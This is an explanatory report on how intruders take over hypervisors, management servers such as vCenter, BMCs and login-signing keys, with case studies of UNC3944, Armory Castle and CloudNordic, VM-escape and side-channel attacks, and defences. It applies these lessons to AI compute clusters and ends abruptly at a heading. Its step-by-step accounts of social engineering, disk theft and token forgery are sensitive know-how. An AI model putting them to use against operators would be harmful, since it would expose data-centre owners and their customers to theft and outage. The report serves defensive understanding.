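# Hypervisor compromise and the management plane as a single point of failure: lessons from cloud virtualisation for the control layer of AI compute clusters

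## What hypervisors and management systems control

Virtualisation means running several simulated computers, called virtual machines, on one physical computer, each with its own operating system. Cloud companies depend on it. A customer who rents a server usually gets a virtual machine on hardware that other customers are using at the same time. The hypervisor is the software that creates these machines and keeps them apart. Engineers call a virtual machine a guest, and the physical server together with its hypervisor the host. Each customer or team that shares the equipment is a tenant.

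A data centre with thousands of hosts also needs software that lets a few administrators run them all. A thin layer of programs therefore has authority over every workload in the building, meaning any program or job that a tenant runs there. Operators of virtualised data centres have had years to learn what they lose when an intruder takes over that layer. The clusters that train and serve AI models are newer, and many run on bare metal, meaning physical servers with no hypervisor. They still have software that assigns jobs to servers, small controllers that can reinstall those servers, and login systems that determine who may use either. It is less clear whether these parts form the same kind of control layer, and the answer affects which of the cloud's defences are worth copying.

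### How a hypervisor keeps guests apart

A hypervisor has to make each guest operating system appear to have a processor, memory, disks and a network card to itself, as an operating system normally does. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways of dividing the hardware. Physical partitioning gives each guest its own disk or network card. Logical partitioning lets guests share processors and memory, with the hypervisor mediating their access. Sharing makes virtualisation cheap, because capacity that one guest leaves idle can go to another, but it also makes the separation between tenants depend on software working correctly.

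The hypervisor controls which parts of the server's memory each guest can reach. Each guest uses its own set of memory addresses, and the hypervisor keeps a table for each guest that translates them into locations in the server's real memory. The guest cannot edit this table, so it has no address that leads to another guest's data. Chandramouli (2018) warns in NIST's *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* that a faulty version of this mechanism could disclose memory belonging to other guests or to the hypervisor, and recommends processors that do the translation in hardware. Devices need similar restrictions because some network cards and disk controllers can read and write main memory directly. A guest with full control of such a device could in principle direct it to any address in the machine. A hardware unit called the IOMMU prevents this by checking each transfer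 against the memory assigned to that guest.

These protections shield the host from its guests and the guests from each other, but they do not shield a guest from its host. Chandramouli's guidance treats everything inside a guest, including its operating system, as untrusted, and treats the hypervisor's core and the hardware as trusted. The hypervisor maintains the translation tables, so it can find any guest's data in memory. The guest's disk is typically a file on storage that the host can open. The hypervisor can also monitor a running guest's network traffic, memory and processes, which Scarfone and colleagues call introspection. A host can also take a snapshot, a saved copy of the guest at one moment. Snapshots include the contents of memory, so they may hold passwords or keys that the guest never wrote to disk.

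Security software inside the guest cannot inspect the host the way the host can inspect the guest. It gets its information from the guest's operating system, which deals only with simulated hardware. An antivirus program can be working perfectly and still report nothing while someone copies the guest's whole disk through the host.

Defenders can use the same asymmetry. A security tool inside a guest can monitor the programs running there in detail, but an attacker who controls the guest's operating system can disable it. Chandramouli therefore recommends monitoring guests from outside, through introspection. That is good advice as long as the host is sound, but an intruder who compromises the host has the monitoring tools too, which is why Scarfone and colleagues describe the hypervisor as a "single point of security failure" for all its guests.

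### What a management server adds

A hypervisor controls only its own host. To avoid logging in to each host separately, operators install a management server, such as VMware's vCenter, that can send commands to all of them. The management plane consists of this server and the other systems through which administrators create, change, move and delete machines. The control plane is the software that assigns workloads to hosts and keeps them running, such as the central servers of Kubernetes. Writers use these terms loosely. For example, *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's security business Mandiant, applies "control plane" to vCenter. The hypervisor, management plane and control plane together form the control layer of a data centre.

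According to Carrera, an intruder who controls vCenter can power off, delete or reconfigure any virtual machine. They can also reset the root password on any host that vCenter manages, which gives them full administrative rights there. They can reach the virtual disks of every application, regardless of file permissions inside the guests. These are ordinary functions that administrators need when a machine fails or locks its owner out.

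The vCenter server is hard to defend for two reasons. First, standard endpoint detection agents, the programs that watch company computers for signs of intrusion, do not run on vCenter or on VMware's hypervisor. Second, many organisations run the servers that check staff logins as virtual machines on the hosts that vCenter manages, while vCenter relies on those same servers to check its own administrators. An intruder who disables the virtual network or encrypts the storage can therefore lock administrators out of vCenter, which they need for recovery. Carrera warns that they must then restore machines manually through individual hosts. Scarfone and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the security of the entire virtual infrastructure relies on the management system, and Carrera is still urging organisations to treat it that way fifteen years later.

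### Three routes to control

An intruder can reach this layer upward from a guest, downward from the management server, or sideways through the login system.

The upward route is an escape, in which the attacker rents or breaks into a guest and then uses a flaw in the hypervisor to take over the host. Chandramouli regards rogue guests as the only source of threat unique to virtualisation, since attacks over the network or through administrators' web pages affect every kind of server. Sharing a host also exposes guests to each other. Scarfone and colleagues point out that traffic between two guests on one host typically never crosses the physical network, where firewalls and other monitoring equipment sit. An attacker can therefore use a carelessly protected guest to reach an important one on the same host.

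A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix, so defenders have had zero days to install one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage it allows. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The base score does not reflect how many machines depend on the flawed program, so a flaw in a program that manages a single test server can score 9.8, the same as a flaw in one that manages a thousand hosts.

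An intruder may not need a software flaw to take the downward route. Someone with an administrator's stolen password can log in to the management server and issue valid commands, which the hosts carry out as usual even if their hypervisors are fully patched. Carrera attributes the intrusions behind the Mandiant guide to weak security architecture and identity design, poorly enforced settings and limited monitoring, and says that no vulnerability in a vendor's product caused them.

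The sideways route starts in a separate system, the central login service that large organisations usually use instead of having every application check passwords itself. The service checks the user once and issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is and what they may access. It signs the token with a signing key, a secret that only the service should hold, and other systems verify the signature before letting the user in. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST report, contrasts two designs. In a stateful design, applications check with a central server whether a session is still valid. In a stateless design, the token carries everything the application needs, which suits very large systems but makes a bad token harder to revoke.

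Whoever steals the signing key of a stateless token system can write valid tokens for any user, including administrators, without knowing a password. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls stateless tokens particularly vulnerable for this reason. If the management server accepts such tokens, the forger can log in as an administrator and do everything the downward route allows. The forged tokens are hard to detect because their signature is genuine. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases defenders could discover the misuse only by studying account activity and logs.

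Which systems a key can access also depends on how carefully those systems check its intended use. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an intrusion in which a key meant only for a vendor's commercial service also gave access to government mailboxes because validation failed. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware and restricting each token to named systems.

### Computers beneath and beside the host

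A server without a hypervisor can still be controlled from outside, because most data-centre servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can switch the main one on or off, reinstall its software and monitor it. The BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and stays available when the server is shut down. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023), an intruder could use a BMC to disable the checks that protect a server's start-up, manipulate data on attached storage, or spread malicious code across a network.

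NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* says that AI servers such as the company's DGX H100 also rely on BMCs, and calls the BMC a "potential compromise plane". NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC software package, and its maker then patched them.

Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on isolated networks, but many do not. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet through an old management protocol. Of these, 24,650 returned password hashes (scrambled passwords). A separate scan by the security company runZero, covered in TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, found 86,000 exposed BMCs. Neither count measures how many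 BMCs have been broken into.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system, which moves some control out of the host's reach. According to *Modes of Operation*, NVIDIA's documentation for its BlueField cards, a virtual switch on the card manages all traffic to and from the host in DPU mode. At start-up, the host has no network access until that switch has loaded its rules. In principle, an intruder who has taken over the host still faces network restrictions that they cannot rewrite.

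By default, the DPU treats the host as trusted, and the host's administrator can change the DPU's mode and update its software. A stricter "zero trust" mode blocks this access, but the data centre's operator has to turn it on. The DPU also adds another privileged computer to the control layer, since whoever administers it controls the host's connection to everything else.

### Blast radius

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how much is exposed or stops working when one component fails or an intruder takes it over. Simple arithmetic shows how sharply it varies.

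Suppose a site has 1,000 hosts with 20 guests each, and every guest runs one workload. One management server then controls 20,000 workloads. Suppose also that the operator has five identical sites, each with its own management server, and that all five servers accept administrator logins signed with the same key.

| What the intruder controls | Workloads exposed | Share of the operator's total |
|---|---|---|
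| One guest | 1 | 0.001% |
| One host | 20 | 0.02% |
| One management server | 20,000 | 20% |
| The shared signing key | 100,000 | 100% |

Escaping from a guest to its host multiplies the exposure by 20, and going from one host to the management server multiplies it by 1,000. An escape is usually technically harder than stealing an administrator's password, but the stolen password can expose far more. The figure of 20 is a minimum. Hosts at one site tend to run the same hypervisor version, so an attacker with a working escape may be able to repeat it wherever they can get a guest. A captured host may also offer a path to the management server.

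The operator could reduce these numbers by dividing authority. If each site had ten management servers, each in charge of 100 hosts, compromising one would expose 2,000 workloads. But the signing key would still give access to all fifty servers, so its compromise would expose all 100,000 workloads. Giving each site its own key would cut that figure to 20,000. The operator gets the full benefit of dividing the management servers only if it divides the login system along the same lines.

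Counting workloads also ignores how much they differ in importance. In the arrangement that Carrera describes, one of the 20,000 guests may be the server that checks administrators' logins. An intruder who controls that guest has taken only one workload out of 100,000, but may need little more to take over the management server and everything under it.

### Secrets read, results altered, service stopped

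An exposed workload has not necessarily been harmed. Chandramouli assesses threats to a hypervisor by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, since an intruder may read secrets, alter results or stop the service.

Someone who controls the host can read a guest's data by copying its disk or taking a snapshot while the guest keeps running, and the owner may not notice. Backups can't undo this, because the data was copied, not lost. For an AI developer, the obvious targets are the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

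Alteration is harder to rule out after an intrusion. An intruder might change files on a guest's disk, or replace the stored image from which an operator creates new machines, so that each new machine starts out compromised. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording a cryptographic checksum of each image file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and recomputing it periodically. This works for images because they should stay the same, but it helps much less with a database or a partly trained model, which changes constantly in normal use.

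Owners notice an outage before any other harm. An intruder who controls the management server can power off or delete every machine it manages. A guest can sometimes disrupt its neighbours without escaping, by consuming too much of the host's capacity. Defenders may also cause an outage. Chandramouli notes that turning off a network port, a reasonable response to an attack from an ordinary server, can cut off several innocent guests when they share that port. Backups help if the systems needed to restore them have survived.

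The same access often lets an intruder cause an outage, copy data and change it, so incidents are easy to misread. Investigators cannot conclude from an outage that anyone copied data, and even if they can prove that an intruder copied a disk, they may not know whether the intruder also changed anything on it.

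## VMware intrusions that began at the management server

Many companies run their data centres on Broadcom's VMware software, which includes the vCenter management server and the ESXi hypervisor. Google has described two campaigns against this software. In 2025, a criminal group persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords, then used the new passwords to get into vCenter. In 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group got in through a flaw that Broadcom had not yet fixed. Neither group had to escape from a guest virtual machine. In 2023, the Danish hosting firm CloudNordic lost its customers' data after intruders reached its central administration and backup systems over one internal network.

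### From a help-desk call to ransomware

UNC3944 is Google's label for a criminal group that overlaps with the better-known Scattered Spider. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes the group's attacks on retailers, airlines and insurers in mid-2025. Mandiant divides a typical attack into five phases, none of which depends on a software flaw. The account is a composite of multiple attacks, illustrated with anonymised logs.

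The attack starts with a phone call to a company's IT help desk. The caller poses as an ordinary employee, using personal details from earlier data breaches, and persuades the staff to reset that employee's password. The account has few privileges, but the intruder can use it to search internal documents for the names of the people who run the virtual machines. The intruder then calls again, posing as an administrator, and gains access to that administrator's account. Mandiant blames the reset process, because the help desk has no reliable way to check who is calling.

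In the second phase the intruder logs in to vCenter. Many organisations let vCenter accept accounts from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's users and their passwords. These logins often need only a password, without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a hardware key. The intruder then uses an administrator's normal powers to take control of the vCenter server's operating system, and installs a legitimate remote-access program there as a way back in.

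The third phase is theft. The intruder uses vCenter to take over the hosts and look for the domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory and stores a scrambled copy of every user's password. The intruder switches this server off, copies the account database from its virtual disk, and switches the server back on. Security software inside the domain controller cannot run while the machine is off, so its logs show at most a shutdown and a restart. The stolen data leaves through the vCenter server, so the rules separating one guest network from another do not stop it.

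The intruder next deletes the backup jobs, the snapshots and the stored copies. Control of Active Directory often brings control of the backup server too, because the same privileged accounts run both. Finally, the intruder shuts down every virtual machine on a host and encrypts the disk files from the hypervisor. Antivirus software on the guests can't stop the encryption because the guests are off.

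The victim loses its services and, with the backups gone, possibly its data. The intruders also have the account database, so a company that rebuilds its servers but keeps its old passwords is still exposed.

Mandiant says the whole sequence can take "mere hours", whereas traditional ransomware groups may spend days or weeks exploring a network. That leaves staff little time to investigate a suspicious login. By the time machines begin to shut down, the intruder already controls the hosts and has destroyed the backups, so Mandiant tells defenders to concentrate their alerts on the first three phases. Mandiant also reports that other ransomware groups have begun to copy the method.

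### Armory Castle's route to the signing key

Armory Castle, which Google used to track as UNC5221, is an espionage group with suspected links to the Chinese state. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) dates one of its intrusions to late August 2026. The group exploited a zero-day in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product that IT staff use to access and repair computers remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's sequel, *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026), published on 19 November, describes what the group did next, including exploiting a second zero-day, in vCenter.

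The fullest news account is by Markovic (2026), in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*. The group moved from the BeyondTrust device to internal Linux appliances that had no endpoint detection software, and then to vCenter. The vCenter flaw, CVE-2026-123890 (severity score 9.8), let anyone who could reach the server over the network open an administrator session without a password. The group was already inside the network, so it did not need vCenter to be reachable from the internet.

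Once in, the group created an administrator account in vCenter's login system and copied vCenter's directory database, which contains the key that signs login tokens. It then moved to an ESXi host and took the Active Directory database from the disk of a Windows virtual machine. Google thinks the group probably sent the stolen files out through the BeyondTrust device where the intrusion had begun.

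Armory Castle and UNC3944 each copied a company's entire account database through the host, where security software inside the guest could not detect it. Armory Castle had also reached the host through appliances that had no such software.

Investigators have described the group using this access to steal data, with no ransom note or mass shutdown to alert the victim. Backups could not have undone the theft. They might have prolonged the problem, because an operator who restores vCenter from an older backup also restores the signing key that the intruders copied.

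According to a Google analyst cited in *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter* (Jones, 2026), investigators had confirmed a small number of compromised organisations, and there were probably more.

Markovic reports that the group had an exploit ready in July and was using it by early September at the latest. Broadcom released a fix on 19 November, so the group had at least ten weeks when no customer could patch. BeyondTrust had disclosed its own flaw on 15 October. A customer who fixed only the BeyondTrust device that day could have had an intruder in vCenter for another five weeks.

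Broadcom offered no workaround, and its advisory did not mention that anyone had exploited the flaw. An administrator who read only the advisory would have known to install the update but had no particular reason to look for an intruder. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 November and set a deadline of 23 November for the fix, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-123890* (2026).

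Customers still on VMware's version 7 software had a harder time. Carrera notes that support for it ended in October 2025. Broadcom directs vCenter 7.0 customers who pay for extended support to its support desk. Customers without it are left to upgrade or to cut the server off from the rest of the network.

Fast patching is still worthwhile. Attackers exploited a different critical vCenter flaw five days after its disclosure (Mascellino, 2026, *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure*). On 24 November 2026, VMware issued another advisory, for what iTnews counted as the third login bypass (*VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw*). An operator who updates within days would escape attacks that start only after disclosure, but would have been weeks too late against Armory Castle.

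### Why the patch does not cancel a stolen key

The update replaces the flawed program code but does not change which signing key vCenter trusts, because the key is data. After the update, an intruder can therefore still use the stolen key to forge tokens that pass vCenter's check.

Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] ARMORY CASTLE Turns vCenter Access Into an Identity Problem*, an analysis from a small threat-intelligence firm, treats patching and investigating stolen logins as separate jobs. Antipov (2026) points out in *Сам себе начальник, сам себе охрана. Хакеры обманули систему доверия VMware*, a Russian news report, that patching does not remove accounts the intruders created.

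Multi-factor authentication (MFA) does not protect against a forged token. The login service normally checks a second proof of identity before it signs a token. An attacker who can sign tokens bypasses that service, and the system that receives the token accepts it as evidence that the check took place.

It is less certain how far Armory Castle used this power. Wes reports that Mandiant saw the new administrator account, the theft of the directory database and the arrival of a second tool that can forge logins, but describes the forging only as a capability, not as an observed event. A victim still has to plan as if it happened, since a forged login looks valid in the records.

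The operator should first install the update that closes the flaw, because otherwise the intruder could use it again and copy the new signing key. The operator should then remove unknown accounts, replace the key, make every system stop trusting the old one, and end all open sessions. These steps deal only with vCenter. The stolen Active Directory database contains scrambled passwords for the rest of the company, which staff must change separately.

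A vCenter key works only on systems that trust that vCenter's login service, whereas intruders used a Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read mail at many organisations. If a company has only one vCenter server, that server's key may still give an intruder access to the whole data centre.

### CloudNordic's administration and backup systems

The attack on CloudNordic depended on access to its central systems, regardless of the brand of hypervisor they ran on. At about 4 a.m. on Friday 18 August 2023, attackers shut down the company's websites, email and customer systems. The same attack hit its sister company, Azero. *Cyber Security Brief 23-09* (2023), by CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, identifies the malware as Faust ransomware and says the attack affected the data of all customers of the two companies.

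The companies had been moving servers from one data centre to another. According to their statement, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Danish Hosting Firms Lose All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack* (2023), staff connected servers from previously separate networks to the internal network they used to manage everything. SecurityWeek reports that some of those servers probably already carried a dormant infection. The move gave the attackers a path from an infected server to the central administration systems, and from there to the backups.

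The attackers encrypted the disks of all CloudNordic's servers, the replicated backup and the secondary backup. A replica protects against a broken disk or a fire in one building, but offers little protection against someone with administrative access to both copies. CloudNordic's secondary backup was reachable from the same network.

Two separate detection failures seem to have contributed. The original infection went unnoticed on the servers, where a security program could in principle have found it. The encryption came from the administration systems, which no security program inside a virtual machine could monitor.

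CloudNordic told its customers that there had been no data breach. Its notice, which LowEndBox reproduces, says the attackers had access to administration systems from which they could encrypt entire disks, but that the company saw no evidence that they had access to the contents of the machines or tried to copy out large amounts of data.

The statement is weaker than the heading "No data breaches" suggests, because the absence of a large transfer does not rule out a small one, and anyone who can encrypt a disk from outside can often read it too. Security Boulevard considered it unclear whether the attackers had taken data. The statement does support the narrower conclusion that the harm CloudNordic could establish was the loss of access to everything its customers had stored.

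Customers who had no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. CloudNordic said it could not and would not pay the ransom, according to the translation in BornCity's *CloudNordic*. The company rebuilt its name, web and mail servers without any data, according to DatacenterDynamics' *danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*. It had also struggled to tell customers what had happened, because its own communication systems were down.

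### Which defences would have interrupted each intrusion

Most of the defences that Mandiant and Carrera recommend restrict who can reach the management server and what one account can do. The table matches the main ones to the steps they would have interrupted. "Unclear" means the public accounts of CloudNordic give too little detail about how the attackers logged in.

| Defence | UNC3944 | Armory Castle | CloudNordic |
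|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for virtualisation administrators | Stops the move from Active Directory to vCenter | No effect on the vCenter flaw | Unclear |
| Phishing-resistant login | Makes the reset password insufficient | No effect on the flaw or on forged tokens | Unclear |
| Isolated management network | Keeps ordinary office computers away from vCenter | Blocks the step from internal appliances to vCenter | Blocks the step from infected servers to central administration |
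| Encrypted disks for login servers | Makes the copied account database unreadable | Same, if the intruder cannot get the disk keys | No effect |
| Backups under separate authority | Keeps a copy for recovery | No effect on theft | Keeps a copy for recovery |
| Central logs and alerts | Can reveal the vCenter login and changes to hosts | Can reveal the new administrator account | Might have given a warning before the encryption |

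The cheapest change is to the help desk's rules. Mandiant recommends that companies ban telephone password resets for privileged accounts and require an in-person check or something equally strong. This would have stopped UNC3944 at its second call to the help desk. The same rule has to cover registering new MFA devices, or a caller could persuade the help desk to accept one.

Separate accounts for virtualisation administrators would have limited the damage even if the call had succeeded. Mandiant suggests using a different login provider for infrastructure, so that an attacker who controls Active Directory no longer controls vCenter as well. It also recommends using narrow roles for daily work and keeping full administrator rights for emergency accounts.

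Phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key that responds only to the genuine site, addresses the same step because a password alone is no longer enough to log in. But Carrera warns that vCenter's built-in accounts, including its most powerful one, do not support modern MFA. Companies should lock those passwords away for emergencies and rely on network restrictions to protect the accounts.

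Armory Castle showed that some of this advice has a drawback. Mandiant tells companies not to connect ESXi hosts directly to Active Directory and to manage them only through vCenter. This removes one route that UNC3944 could use, but it also makes vCenter a more complete single point of failure, which is a problem if an attacker can bypass its login check. Carrera's later guide describes a partial fix. From ESXi 8.0, operators can remove the command-line access that vCenter's service account has on each host. An intruder in vCenter could still shut down or delete virtual machines, but would find it harder to take over the hosts.

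Network isolation is the only defence in the table that bears directly on all three intrusions. Carrera recommends allowing only dedicated administrator workstations to connect to the management network, with no route from guests, office computers or general-purpose appliances. Exploiting Armory Castle's flaw required a network connection to vCenter. If the internal Linux appliances had lacked that connection, the group would have needed another way in.

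The rule is hard to keep. Remote-support products give IT staff access to important systems, so a company may deliberately leave open the path that an intruder who had compromised such a product would want. CloudNordic had separate networks, but cabling during a move connected them. An operator therefore has to retest the separation after every migration.

An intruder who controls the vCenter server can switch off its built-in firewall, so Carrera puts the main restrictions on network equipment in front of the server. These restrictions also cover outbound traffic, since a management server has little reason to contact the open internet. UNC3944 sent its stolen data out through vCenter, and a strict outbound rule on that equipment could have blocked the transfer even after the group had taken control of the server.

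Mandiant recommends encrypting the virtual disks of domain controllers and other login servers so that an intruder who copies a disk can't read it. The keys have to stay out of the intruder's reach, so Carrera proposes a separate key server for these machines. Carrera would also remove the rights to clone and export machines from standard administrator roles. An intruder with full control of vCenter might restore those rights, but the change would at least create an event that defenders could notice.

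Disk encryption keeps data secret but doesn't stop ransomware from making it unavailable, because ransomware can encrypt files that are already encrypted. Mandiant relies on two host settings to counter the final phase of UNC3944's attacks. One blocks direct command-line logins to the host, and the other lets the host run only software from signed packages. Mandiant says the second would have blocked the group's ransomware. Neither setting prevents anyone with an administrator's account from deleting virtual machines through vCenter.

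**Backups.** Companies can survive such a deletion if their backups are under separate administrative control. Mandiant recommends giving the backup server its own accounts, outside Active Directory, with separate MFA. It also recommends immutable storage, which prevents even a full administrator from deleting a copy before a set date. With these measures in place, UNC3944 could not have completed its fourth phase using the accounts it had stolen.

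A single backup system that CloudNordic's administration network could not reach would have served the company better than the two it had. Mandiant also advises companies to keep login servers and recovery tools off the virtualisation platform they protect, and to rehearse recovery on the assumption that an administrator's account has been compromised.

**Logs.** Logs stored on a host are unreliable once an intruder controls it, and ESXi hosts without permanent log storage lose their logs when they restart. Mandiant therefore recommends sending copies to a central server as events happen. It also recommends turning on ESXi's audit log, which is off by default. The standard log records that someone typed a command, while the audit log also records where the login came from and whether the command worked.

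Alerts have to be quick as well as complete. Carrera describes intruders who created a local account, installed a backdoor and deleted the account within minutes. A weekly review of the administrator list would miss that account. Routine maintenance can produce any one suspicious event alone, so Wes recommends looking for a sequence, such as a new administrator account, then access to the directory database, then sessions from internal appliances.

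Central logging also depends on the host recording events accurately. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility* (2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a group it calls Warp Panda, also known as Armory Castle, exploited an ESXi flaw in early 2026. The flaw let someone with administrator rights perform certain operations without creating a log entry. Broadcom fixed it in July.

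The flaw scored only 2.7 for severity, presumably because an attacker needs administrator rights to use it. For a group that regularly obtains those rights, the flaw disables part of the remaining defence. A central server cannot store a log entry that the host never wrote. Records from network equipment can fill some of the gap, since they show large or unusual transfers whatever the host reports, but they show little of what happened inside the host. If an operator's hosts had the flaw in early 2026, a lack of suspicious log entries does not prove that there was no intruder.

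## Escapes from a virtual machine to its host

UNC3944 and Armory Castle reached their victims' hosts through vCenter. An escape starts from a guest instead, and may give the attacker control of the host or only a way to read data there. In a company's own data centre, the attacker first has to break into a guest, whereas in a public cloud anyone can rent one with full administrator rights inside it.

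### Where a guest's input meets the host's code

A hypervisor cannot seal a guest off completely, because the guest needs things that only the host can provide. When a guest writes to its disk or sends a network packet, it uses an imitation device, and a program on the host has to read the request and carry it out. On Linux hosts, KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, usually runs the guest on the processor, and a separate program such as QEMU imitates the devices. For each guest, VMware's ESXi starts a helper process called VMX, which handles the slower devices and conveniences such as a shared clipboard.

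These programs must handle whatever the guest sends, including requests that no normal operating system would make. If a programmer forgot to check the length of a request, an attacker may be able to write past the end of the memory reserved for it and change what the program does next. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites errors of this kind in QEMU's emulated graphics and network cards. VMware confines VMX to a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over VMX still needs a second flaw to control the host.

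Guests also share the processor. Its cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and its branch predictor guesses which instructions will come next so that the processor can start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can detect those traces by timing memory accesses, and can sometimes infer the data from them. Researchers published the best-known of these leaks, Spectre, in 2018 and have found many more since. The attacker doesn't have to alter any program on the host, so conventional monitoring has little to detect.

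### The VMware flaws of March 2025

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom released fixes for three flaws in advisory VMSA-2025-0004. According to Rapid7 (2025), Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center reported all three, and Broadcom had information that attackers were already exploiting them. One flaw leaks memory from the VMX process, another lets the attacker run code inside VMX, and the third lets the attacker escape the sandbox into the host's kernel. An attacker who controls one guest can combine them to take control of its host. SecurityWeek quotes Broadcom as saying that the attacker must already have administrator or root rights in the guest.

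The best evidence of how long attackers had been able to do this comes from an intrusion that the security company Huntress interrupted in December 2025, in which someone had deployed a toolkit for escaping from ESXi guests. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* concludes with moderate confidence that the toolkit exploits the same three flaws. Folder names that the developers left in the files date a general communication tool to 2 November 2023 and the escape program to 19 February 2024, just over a year before Broadcom's fix. These dates suggest when someone built the tools, but they don't establish when anyone first used them against a victim.

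The toolkit covered 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. Broadcom no longer fixes version 6 and earlier, so owners of those hosts cannot get a patch. Once on the host, the intruder could send it commands from any guest over a channel that bypasses the network. Firewalls and network monitors would not have recorded those commands, so a defender who can't trust the host's own logs loses one of the few checks left.

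Huntress has high confidence that the attacker got in through a SonicWall VPN, a device for remote access. By the time of the escape, the attacker was already using a domain administrator's stolen account. If the victim's vCenter accepted that account, the attacker could have reached the hosts by logging in. An escape also works against a company that keeps separate accounts for virtualisation, as Mandiant recommends, because it bypasses vCenter's login.

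Huntress stopped the intrusion before the attacker could finish, and thinks it might have ended in ransomware. *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by February 2026 CISA had confirmed that ransomware groups were exploiting the sandbox flaw. Many owners had still not installed the fix. The Shadowserver Foundation counted more than 30,000 internet-exposed ESXi systems that could still be vulnerable on 8 January 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

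### Reading secrets through the processor

Researchers at ETH Zurich published the VMScape attack in September 2025. They ran a malicious guest on a host with an AMD Zen 4 processor and unmodified KVM and QEMU. The guest could read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second by influencing branch prediction while QEMU was running. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the researchers located and copied a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

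The paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. The Linux kernel documentation also lists several other Intel generations and processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. Xen, a rival hypervisor, is not listed as affected. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, relays the blogger Olivier Lambert's explanation that a guest's request on KVM often makes QEMU run immediately, whereas Xen passes requests through a queue, so the program that handles them is much less likely to run on the same processor.

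Linux developers fixed VMScape by clearing the branch predictor after a guest has run and before QEMU resumes. The researchers expected this to slow common use only slightly, though the slowdown depends on how often the guest calls on QEMU. Gupta (2025) proposed a lighter fix that clears only the record of recent branches, and published network tests of both versions. In one test with a single virtual processor, the original fix cut throughput by 4.3%, while the lighter one did not reduce it. With four virtual processors, the original fix changed throughput by less than 1%.

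**L1TF Reloaded.** Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at VU Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham took a secret from another guest on a commercial cloud. Their paper, *Rain*, describes tests on a local server, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). They rented the cloud machines through the ordinary customer interface but reserved whole hosts, with both companies' permission, so that no real customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that hosts shared between customers run the same hardware and software.

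L1TF is a flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation that lets a guest read data from the cache nearest to its processor core. Intel fixed it in later hardware. On older processors, a complete software fix would require turning off the hardware address translation that efficiently separates guests' memory, and doing that would make the system too slow to be practical. Cloud companies instead emptied the cache before a guest ran and kept guests that did not trust each other off the same core. But the hypervisor could still run alongside a guest on the same core. The researchers used a second, seemingly harmless weakness to make the hypervisor load another guest's data into the cache, where L1TF exposed it.

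The attack leaked about one byte a second. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the private key of a web server in another guest, and the successful ones took 14.2 hours on average. The time varied widely because the first step alone could take half an hour or three days. Heavy activity from other guests made little difference, and all ten attempts under those conditions succeeded. AWS and Google told the researchers that their monitoring had detected none of this activity over several months.

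On AWS the same attack revealed only non-sensitive data about the host. AWS's Nitro hypervisor does not keep guests' memory in its own address space, so the attacker could not make it load that memory. Google responded by deploying a similar protection, which hides sensitive memory from the hypervisor until it is needed, and paid the team a bounty of more than $150,000. Both companies also installed a Linux patch that removes the second weakness. Hertogh and colleagues think the memory protection matters more than the patch. In 2020 Google had tried to remove every such weakness it could find in KVM, and the team still found one. The researchers say that hiding memory slows performance only slightly, and that the hard part is deciding which data counts as secret.

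The attack requires the attacker's guest to share a host with the victim's, but the affected hardware is not rare. From the two companies' public specifications, the researchers estimated that four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose machine types, and four of Google's twenty Intel-based types, might run on affected processors.

At these speeds, the direct danger is to keys rather than large files. One terabyte of model weights would take about 1,000 years to copy at 32 bytes a second, and more than 30,000 years at one byte a second. Once the attacker has found a 256-byte key, copying it would take eight seconds at the faster speed and a little over four minutes at the slower one. If that key unlocks the storage holding a developer's checkpoints, the attacker can copy them by a faster route.

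### VMware's advisory of November 2026

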